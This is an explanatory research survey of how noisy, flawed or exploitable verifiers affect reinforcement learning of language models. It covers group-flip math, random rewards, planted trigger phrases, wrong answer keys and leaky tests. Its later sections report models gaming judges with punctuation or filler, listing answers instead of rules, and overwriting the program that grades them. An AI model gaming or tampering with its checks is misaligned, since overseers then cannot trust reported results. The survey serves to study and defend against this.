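The way GRPO calculates advantages explains most of the difference. When noise flips a whole group, each reward $r_i$ becomes $1-r_i$. The group mean becomes one minus the old mean, and the standard deviation stays the same. Every advantage therefore changes sign:

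$$A_i'=\frac{(1-r_i)-(1-\mathrm{mean}(r))}{\mathrm{std}(r)}=-A_i.$$

If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

$$E[A_i']=(1-p)A_i-p\,A_i=(1-2p)A_i.$$

Here $1-2p$ equals $J$. The noise scales the expected advantage by exactly $J$, without the further loss from a larger standard deviation. The estimate of $1/J$ is correct for this kind of noise. With 25 percent of groups flipped, reaching 0.1 percent wrong responses would take 126 time units, compared with 870 when the same error rates apply to each response separately.

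Independent flips reduce the expected advantage more than group flips do. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a flip rate of 10 percent, group flips leave 80 percent of the gradient on every prompt. Independent flips leave 76 percent when a quarter of the responses are right and 50 percent when 95 percent are right.

Independent flips can also give different rewards to equally good responses. Suppose all 16 responses to a prompt are right. A perfect verifier gives them equal rewards, so the model learns nothing from the group, and flipping the whole group doesn't change that. If each verdict flips separately with probability 0.1, the rewards differ in 81 percent of such groups. When the verifier rejects just one response, that response has an advantage of −3.87 and the other fifteen have 0.26 each, so training pushes strongly against a right answer. Groups in which every response is right become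 more common as the model improves, so this noise does more harm later in training.

Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole questions because they thought that flipping them for single answers would only slow convergence and hardly affect the final result. Plesner and colleagues found the reverse, at least within the length of their runs. Their models also started out much better at the task, so more of their groups already contained only correct answers.

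The group-level sweep for Qwen3 8B used three to six runs per noise level. Plesner and colleagues averaged two late evaluations at fixed steps instead of picking each run's best score. By this measure, the model scored 0.890 without noise and stayed within one point of that at every noise level up to 20 percent. It lost 1.4 points at 25 percent and 2.0 at 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval at 20 percent noise runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate loss. Performance fell steeply beyond 30 percent noise, with best scores of 0.817 at 40 percent and 0.599 at 50 percent.

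At 40 percent, the share of problems the model solved on a single attempt fell from 81.4 to 75.6 percent, but with sixteen attempts it solved 89.4 percent either way. The model could still find solutions but produced them less reliably.

Plesner and colleagues also tried multiple-choice science questions with a different training algorithm. Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.540 to 0.600 without noise and to 0.603 with 30 percent of groups flipped. Each figure comes from one run, so this is only weak evidence that the tolerance extends beyond code.

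The algebra of group flips has two limits in practice. With ratio clipping, an update with advantage $-A$ is not always the exact opposite of one with advantage $A$. Flips also leave the format penalty unchanged, so training on a reversed group still teaches the model to mark its code properly.

A second sweep with separate error rates shows that errors with the same $J$ and the same sharing across a group can still produce different training signals. For each group, one random decision determined whether all passes became failures, and another determined whether all failures became passes. If both happen, passes and failures swap. If only one happens, all the rewards are equal and the group carries no information. With both rates at 0.25, 56 percent of groups are correct, 6 percent are reversed and 38 percent carry no information, whereas a single flip at 25 percent leaves 75 percent correct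 and reverses 25 percent. Both halve the expected advantage relative to clean rewards, but the single flip produces twice the variance. Swapping the two error rates leaves these probabilities unchanged, so this sweep cannot show whether false positives or false negatives are worse.

Real verifiers' errors are neither independent nor perfectly correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a measured correlation of 0.53 between verifier failures on eight responses to the same prompt, although part of it may reflect the prompt's difficulty. Real errors also tend to repeat, whereas Plesner and colleagues drew new flips each time a problem came up. If the rewards for the same group were reversed on every pass, as can happen with a wrong answer key, $J$ would be −1 for that prompt and the model would steadily learn the wrong answer.

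### Random rewards that improve some models

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, on random rewards. Each response received a reward of 1 with probability one half, whatever it contained. Such a reward has $J=0$, so the model should not improve, but after 300 steps its accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for training on correct rewards. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and even 0.001 also produced large gains, at different speeds, but a reward that was always 0 changed nothing.

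The other experiments at $J=0$ had very different results.

| Experiment | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues, Python | Qwen2.5-3B | 12.8% to 13.4% |
| Lv and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | Collapse |
| Plesner and colleagues, Python | Qwen3 8B | 0.487 to 0.599 at best |
| Shao and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% to 70.8% |
| Shao and colleagues, mathematics | Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models | Little change or a decline |

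The format penalty can explain Plesner and colleagues' gain because it still rewarded the model for writing a block of code. In their sweep with separate error rates, the best score at $J=0$ was even higher, at 0.781. Shao and colleagues' coin-toss rewards had no such signal, so their result needs another explanation.

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards do not favour right answers under GRPO, even when most of the model's answers are right. GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward, so it reinforces some responses and penalises others. If most of the responses it reinforces are right, so are most of those it penalises, and the two effects cancel.

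Their own explanation is clipping, which limits how far GRPO changes the probability of a token (a word or part of one). GRPO usually makes several updates on each batch of responses. It stops raising a token's probability once the token is, say, 1.2 times as likely as when the model generated the batch, and stops lowering it at 0.8 times. A token with an initial probability of 0.01 can reach both limits, but one that starts at 0.9 can't reach the upper limit, which would be 1.08. Clipping therefore blocks some updates that make common tokens less likely, but none that make them more likely. Random rewards produce both kinds of update equally often, so the net effect is a bias towards whatever the model already tends to write.

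This fits Rad and colleagues' theory better than it first appears. They prove that clipping does not affect the main term of their equation when the learning rate is small. But that term is proportional to $J$, so it vanishes at $J=0$, and only small effects like clipping remain to move the model in a consistent direction.

Clipping reinforces one useful habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writing Python code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65 percent of its answers to mathematics problems, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9 percent of the answers with code and 28.0 percent of those without. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6 percent. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this shift alone would have raised overall accuracy by about 10 percentage points, nearly half of the gain from training. Starting every answer with "Let's solve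 this using Python" added 15.0 points without training. The same prompt lowered the accuracy of the Llama and OLMo models, which had no effective coding habit.

Shao and colleagues tested the explanation by removing clipping in three ways. They switched it off in the code in one set of runs, and in two others they changed the batch sizes so that each batch received only one update and clipping could not take effect. Random rewards produced no reliable gain over about 650 steps in any of the three setups. Individual runs sometimes improved a lot and sometimes got worse, much as random drift would predict. The first version of *Spurious Rewards* left the exact mechanism to future work, while the ICML 2026 version proposes clipping bias as the explanation.

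Chen and colleagues (2026) partly agree with this account in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They find that clipping under random rewards makes a model's outputs more predictable, but that this is not enough to improve accuracy. This is consistent with the coding example, where the gain depended on which behavior became more predictable. Rad and colleagues also used standard clipping, and their model gained only 0.6 points at $J=0$.

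Contamination may also explain the gains. If the pretraining data included the test problems or close variants, any training that made the model more confident might bring back memorized answers. Random rewards added 10.2 points on the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2025 edition, whose problems postdate the model's training data, the rewards other than the correct ones changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Shao and colleagues also found that the model stopped using code when they retold familiar problems with a different story. Both findings suggest that the gains depend on familiar material. But each edition of AIME has only 30 problems, so 4.5 points is less than two problems, and the two editions may differ in difficulty. Chen and colleagues argue that contamination cannot fully explain the gains, and propose a model of how random rewards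 can help without it.

The strength of the starting model also seems to matter. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved only after about 100 steps of random rewards, and it gained 4.9 points on a second competition benchmark, much less than the 7B version did. Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models retain more from pretraining that such training can bring out. But size cannot be the main factor, since Llama-3.1-8B is larger than both and did not benefit. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly under every reward except the random one, which agrees with the collapse that Lv and colleagues saw in Qwen2.5-7B at a 50 percent flip rate.

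These results make high scores under noisy rewards harder to interpret. Shao and colleagues recommend testing training methods on several families of models. Training the same model with random rewards would be another useful control. Suppose a noisy verifier brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 72 percent on MATH-500. That would be 78 percent of the gain from correct rewards. But random rewards brought the model to 70.8 percent and correct rewards to 78.5 percent, so the noisy verifier would have added only 1.2 of the 7.7 points between them.

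## Systematic verifier errors that a language model can learn to trigger

A model can learn to trigger a verifier's systematic errors, but it can't gain more reward from random ones by changing how it writes. For example, a checker might accept any number close to the right one, or a judge might favour a certain phrase. Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in an otherwise perfect verifier.

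### Planted errors in an arithmetic task

The task was to add and subtract between three and six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check these sums exactly, so the researchers always knew the true reward. Egashira and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four responses to each. Each run used a verifier with a different error. The table shows the percentage of 500 fresh problems that the trained models solved on one attempt.

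| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
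| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

They sort the outcomes into three kinds. In a delay, the true reward lags behind its level in clean training but ends close to it. In a plateau, it rises and then stays at a lower level. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes to almost zero. They class the random errors and the false negatives as delays, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind clean training after 500 steps when the verifier rejected half of its right answers at random.

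A model can often get around a systematic false negative by giving correct answers in a form that the verifier accepts. In the most extreme test, the verifier rejected every correct answer in English, and nearly all correct answers were in English at first. $J$ therefore started close to zero, but the error only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo kept answering in English but added repetitive words that made the language identifier misclassify its answers. A model cannot get around the error if the verifier rejects every answer to a whole class of questions, because the model then gets no signal about them.

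Because the verifier accepted near misses, the model learned to get close to the right answer, and the false-positive rate rose to almost 1 within about 50 steps. After that, all four responses to nearly every problem earned a reward of 1, so their advantages were zero and training stalled.

Narrowing this tolerance could make the result worse. Egashira and colleagues halved the accepted range by keeping only the part above or only the part below the right answer. If the right answer is 100 and the tolerance is 10 percent, the original verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, while a one-sided verifier might accept only 100 to 110. The one-sided verifier makes fewer errors at the start. But a model that can't yet compute the exact sum is most likely to have its answer accepted if it guesses about 105, so training teaches it to overestimate. Both one-sided versions did worse than the symmetric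 one, especially for OLMo, which collapsed instead of plateauing.

### Why one keyword did more damage than another

Either keyword guaranteed a reward, and a model could have added either one to an otherwise normal answer. Models rewarded for "Certainly" did roughly this, opening their responses with the word and continuing with mostly correct arithmetic. Models rewarded for "python" began to write Python-like code, which they could not run, and made up its output. Even with 16 attempts per problem, the trained Qwen model solved only 4.0 percent of problems, compared with 86.2 percent before training.

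Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. Take the $n$ sampled responses that contain a trigger $t$, and let $a_1,\dots,a_n$ be the advantages they would have under a perfect verifier. The conditional advantage of the trigger is their average:

$$C(t)=\frac{a_1+a_2+\dots+a_n}{n}.$$

A positive $C(t)$ means that responses with the trigger are right more often than the average response. On the earlier prompt, right responses have an advantage of about 1.73 and wrong ones about −0.58. If 40 percent of the responses with the trigger are right, $C(t)$ is 0.4 × 1.73 − 0.6 × 0.58 ≈ 0.35. If only 10 percent are right, it is about −0.35.

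To test the idea, the researchers trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word trigger phrase. Each phrase appeared in 5 to 15 percent of the model's responses before training. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern.

| Phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
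| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases associated with right answers led to a plateau, whether they were common or rare. Common phrases associated with wrong answers led to collapse. With "reason step by", for instance, the model repeated its instructions over and over. Rare phrases associated with wrong answers mostly disappeared and did little harm.

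The last result is surprising, because even a rare trigger always earns the full reward. A possible explanation comes from Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*. When two responses to a prompt earn the same reward, ordinary gradient training favours whichever is already more probable:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}\ \propto\ (\pi_1-\pi_2)(1-V),$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are their probabilities and $V$ is the share of all responses that the verifier accepts. The formula assumes separate parameters for each prompt, so it applies only loosely to a language model. But it suggests that a rare trigger loses ground to right answers that earn the same reward, and a common one may not.

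The starting model matters for the same reason. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that error had no effect on it. It did worse than the base models, however, when the verifier accepted near misses. It could already get close to the right answer, and its performance collapsed at most tolerances.

### Why a high J at the start does not protect

Neither keyword's effect would show up in error rates measured before training. A made-up example, not taken from these papers, shows how training with a verifier that has an excellent $J$ can still teach a model to give wrong answers.

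Suppose a verifier accepts 95 percent of right answers and rejects all wrong answers except one rare type, the exploit, which it always accepts. At the start, the model is right 25 percent of the time and produces one exploit for every 1,000 right answers. The false-positive rate is then about 0.0003 and the false-negative rate is 0.05, so $J$ is about 0.95.

The replicator equation, which biologists use to model evolution, is a simple description of what training does next. Each type of response $i$ has a share $p_i$ and an average observed reward $f_i$, and its share grows if that reward is above the overall average $\bar f$:

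$$\frac{dp_i}{dt}=p_i\,(f_i-\bar f).$$

The overall average cancels when one compares the exploit with right answers:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_{\text{exploit}}}{p_{\text{right}}}=1-0.95=0.05,\qquad \frac{p_{\text{exploit}}}{p_{\text{right}}}=\frac{e^{0.05t}}{1000}.$$

The exploit becomes as common as right answers when $e^{0.05t}=1000$, at about $t=138$.

| Time | Right answers | Exploits | Observed reward | $J$ |
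|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.025% | 0.24 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 99.8% | 0.16% | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| 50 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 100 | 87.1% | 12.9% | 0.96 | −0.05 |
| 138 | 50% | 50% | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| 200 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 1.00 | −0.05 |

Training first removes the ordinary wrong answers, and soon almost every wrong answer left is an exploit, which the verifier always accepts. The false-positive rate therefore climbs towards 1, and $J$ falls below zero at about $t=11$, just as the share of right answers peaks. The sign of $J$ sets the direction of learning throughout, but $J$ moves away from the value the designers measured. Monitoring the observed reward would not reveal this change, because that reward never falls.

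The hundred-state example for Theorem 16 has the same structure, since almost all of its reward readings are correct and the learner still settles on a bad state. A fixed corruption budget would not cover the exploit, because corrupted rewards accumulate for as long as training runs.

The timing in this example is less reliable than its direction. Ordinary policy gradients change rare responses much more slowly than the replicator equation does, so the exploit would take much longer to catch up. In a real run, the model also has to sample the exploit before training can reinforce it, and at the start only about 0.4 percent of groups of 16 responses would contain one. Gupta and Joshi list a theory of exploitable errors under GRPO as an open problem.

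Whether the exploit gains on right answers depends on which the verifier accepts more often. If the verifier accepted every right answer, the ratio would stay at 1 to 1,000, and if it accepted the exploit less often than right answers, the exploit would disappear. Egashira and colleagues found something similar when they made the verifier accept wrong responses with the keyword "python" only some of the time. At 80 percent acceptance, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and Qwen's true reward started to fall but recovered after about 100 steps. At 50 percent, the models stopped exploiting the keyword and learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier.

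### Occasional use of a perfect verifier

Designers may have a verifier they trust, such as careful human review, that is impractical to use on every response. Egashira and colleagues tested this situation by switching between the flawed verifier and the exact one.

When the exact verifier was used once every 10 steps, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. The run with the "python" trigger still collapsed, but slightly more slowly. Using the exact verifier every second step prevented the collapse. Over a full run of 500 steps, the first schedule needs 12,800 exact verdicts and the second needs 64,000.

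In most cases the model kept producing the trigger it had learned from the flawed verifier, but came to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed verifier then accepted every response, so the advantages were zero on steps that used it, and nearly all further learning came from steps that used the exact verifier.

Some outside check like this seems necessary. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that even the complete record of a training run does not help detect wrong responses that the verifier accepts, and can be insufficient to determine the model's true accuracy. The paper proposes a correction that uses true labels from audits of some responses. In its contextual bandit experiments, the correction reduced exploits and increased correct responses.

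### Errors tied to particular questions

A wrong answer key also causes systematic errors, but no phrase or style triggers them across questions. The model can benefit only by giving the specific wrong answer that the key lists. Zhu and Kang study this case in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*.

Zhu and Kang began with a dataset from Shao and colleagues in which every answer key was supposed to be wrong. The keys were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked incorrect. Earlier work had found that training on these keys gave a MATH-500 score within 5 points of training on correct ones. Zhu and Kang inspected 20 of the keys and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to match the same answer written in a different form. They used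 GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a second model to find such cases, and removed 16.4 percent of the dataset.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on the remaining answer keys than when trained on correct ones, and 8.5 and 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did no better than when it was rewarded just for putting its final answer in a box. The drop in accuracy grew steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10 percent to 9.8 points at 100 percent. Training with random numbers as keys left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its scores before training.

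The model could still trigger some of these errors. The wrong answer keys were its own earlier mistakes, so it earned about two and a half times as much reward on them as on correct keys. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the model for answers it already favours and it stops exploring others. Its responses became shorter, and it solved fewer problems than the untrained model when given several attempts at each.

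Five alternatives to plain GRPO did not help much when half the keys were wrong. All of them finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind GRPO with correct keys, including the forward correction of Cai and colleagues, even though it was given the true error rates.

Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than after training on the corrected ones. These are by far the largest models in the experiments described here, so wrong answer keys can harm large models as well as small ones.

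### Leaky tests that did little harm

Weak test suites for code seem more dangerous, because they reward the same wrong programs every time. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured their effect in an experiment whose main question and decision rule were fixed in advance. Five runs of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct trained on 250 short Python tasks from MBPP with the original tests, about three per task. Five more runs trained the same model on the same tasks with about 105 automatically generated tests per task. Each run lasted 400 steps.

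The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training, but the models trained on them did only 0.20 points worse on 292 other tasks, with an upper confidence bound of 0.75 points on this gap. The share of accepted programs that were wrongly rewarded did not grow, either here or in a follow-up with two other small models over 800 steps, although one of the follow-up tests could have missed a moderate rise. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. Zhang concludes that training selected existing errors instead of teaching the models to exploit the tests.

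The experiment had limited room to show a loss because training raised scores by only about 2 points overall. A loss at the upper bound would have been roughly a third of that gain. The extra tests also had faults. Zhang examined every rewarded program that failed them and found that only 48 percent were clearly wrong. Others failed because the tests were wrong, used invalid inputs or ran out of time.

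A wrong answer that the verifier accepts on only one question may do less harm than one it accepts on every question, because a network uses the same parameters for all questions. Li and colleagues tested this with a network of about 100,000 parameters that learned single-digit multiplication. For each of 64 questions, the verifier also accepted one wrong answer. This answer was different for every question in some runs and the same for all questions in others, but the number of verifier errors was the same in both. Before training, about 13 percent of the model's accepted answers were wrong.

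| Extra wrong answer | Accepted answers that were wrong | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Different for every question | 2.5% | 97.4% |
| The same for all questions | 16.0% | 84.0% |

When the verifier accepts a given wrong answer on only one question, training on the other 63 makes the model less likely to give that answer, even on the first question. This doesn't happen when the verifier accepts the answer on every question. The effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the network. The 16 percent figure is an average of very uneven runs and is not clearly higher than the starting value, but at a larger learning rate the shared error grew strongly in all ten runs.

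Verifier repairs can therefore differ greatly in value even if they remove the same number of errors. In a separate test, Li and colleagues started with both kinds of error and fixed one or the other. Accuracy was 98.7 percent when they removed the shared answer and 90.9 percent when they removed the scattered errors. At the larger learning rate, the gap was 38 points.

Li and colleagues suggest that this could explain why earlier studies disagree. Each of Zhang's leaky tests accepted wrong programs for only one task, whereas a keyword like "python" can get wrong answers accepted on every problem. They call this a hypothesis because nobody has measured how widely errors are shared in those larger experiments. The hypothesis would also explain why wrong answer keys did more damage than random errors at similar rates but did not cause the collapse that a keyword can.

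### Exploits that nobody planted

Language models have also learned to trigger errors in verifiers that researchers were trying to make accurate. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker marked the answers first, and a small language model rechecked those it rejected. The rule-based checker almost never accepted a wrong answer but rejected about 14 percent of right ones. With an off-the-shelf model as the second judge, the average score on six benchmarks rose from 55.0 to 57.3.

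The team then fine-tuned the second judge to make it more accurate. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62 percent of the correct ones, up from 49 percent, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But it was a worse source of reward. After about 450 training iterations, the observed reward rose sharply while the true reward, as estimated by GPT-4o, fell steeply, because the model had learned to submit single symbols or long stretches of meaningless text. The model's best score before the collapse was 55.6.

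The off-the-shelf judge may have avoided exploitation only by luck. When Huang and colleagues tested it directly with several kinds of deceptive answer, it accepted between 5 and 26 percent of them. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to discover these flaws. If so, a stronger model might exploit a verifier that worked well with a weaker one. A judge that gave its verdict without writing out its reasoning first was much harder to fool. In a training run with this judge, the observed reward stayed within 0.004 of the estimated true reward.

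Larger judges have the same weakness. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4o accepted responses containing only punctuation in up to 35 percent of cases, and that some large open models accepted a generic opening phrase with no answer after it 60 to 90 percent of the time. Gupta and Joshi report that in one training run against such a judge, about 94 percent of the model's outputs became an opening phrase of this kind.

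A model can also exploit a strict program that checks the wrong property. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles that ask for a general rule explaining why some trains go east and others west. A good answer might be that trains with a red car go east. The checker tested only whether the answer gave each train the right direction, so a list of the eastbound trains would also pass.

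The test for such lists was to rename all the trains and cars and check the same answer again, since only a real rule still works after renaming. Models from the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3 often gave lists, and the GPT-4 family and Ministral never did. GPT-5-mini gave none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. These models differ in many ways besides their training, so the comparison doesn't establish that RLVR was the cause.

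A controlled experiment by Helff and colleagues provides better evidence. They trained two copies of the same model, one with the original checker and one with the renaming test. A gap between the observed reward and the reward under renaming opened and kept growing with the original checker, but stayed near zero with the renaming test. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gap with the original checker began at about step 250 and reached 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500.

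Exploits are most damaging when the model can change the verifier. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which Phi-4-mini learned to overwrite the program that graded its code. It did so in 99.9 percent of attempts, and its true success rate fell to 1.2 percent. In another study, six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. Two, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. The others cheated little or not at all.

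### Small models and few agents

The evidence on exploitable errors comes mostly from small models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model, and few train a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment with OLMo3-32B and saw the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse, though only for 250 steps of the same arithmetic task. Their planted errors were also simpler than those of a real verifier, which may have several flaws at once. When they combined the "Certainly" trigger with the rejection of English answers, Qwen switched to Chinese and so never learned to use the trigger, while OLMo collapsed completely.

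Larger models could find more exploits, as the results for GPT-5-mini at high reasoning effort suggest, but they also earn more reward legitimately. Gupta and Joshi report that models are most likely to learn to tamper with a grader when legitimate reward is scarce.

The largest research gap concerns agents that use tools to complete long tasks. Gupta and Joshi found no study that trained a model against the checkers for such tasks to see whether it would learn to exploit them. Audits have found many flaws in these checkers. In one audit, an automated attacker got a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 28.5 percent of a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair problems.
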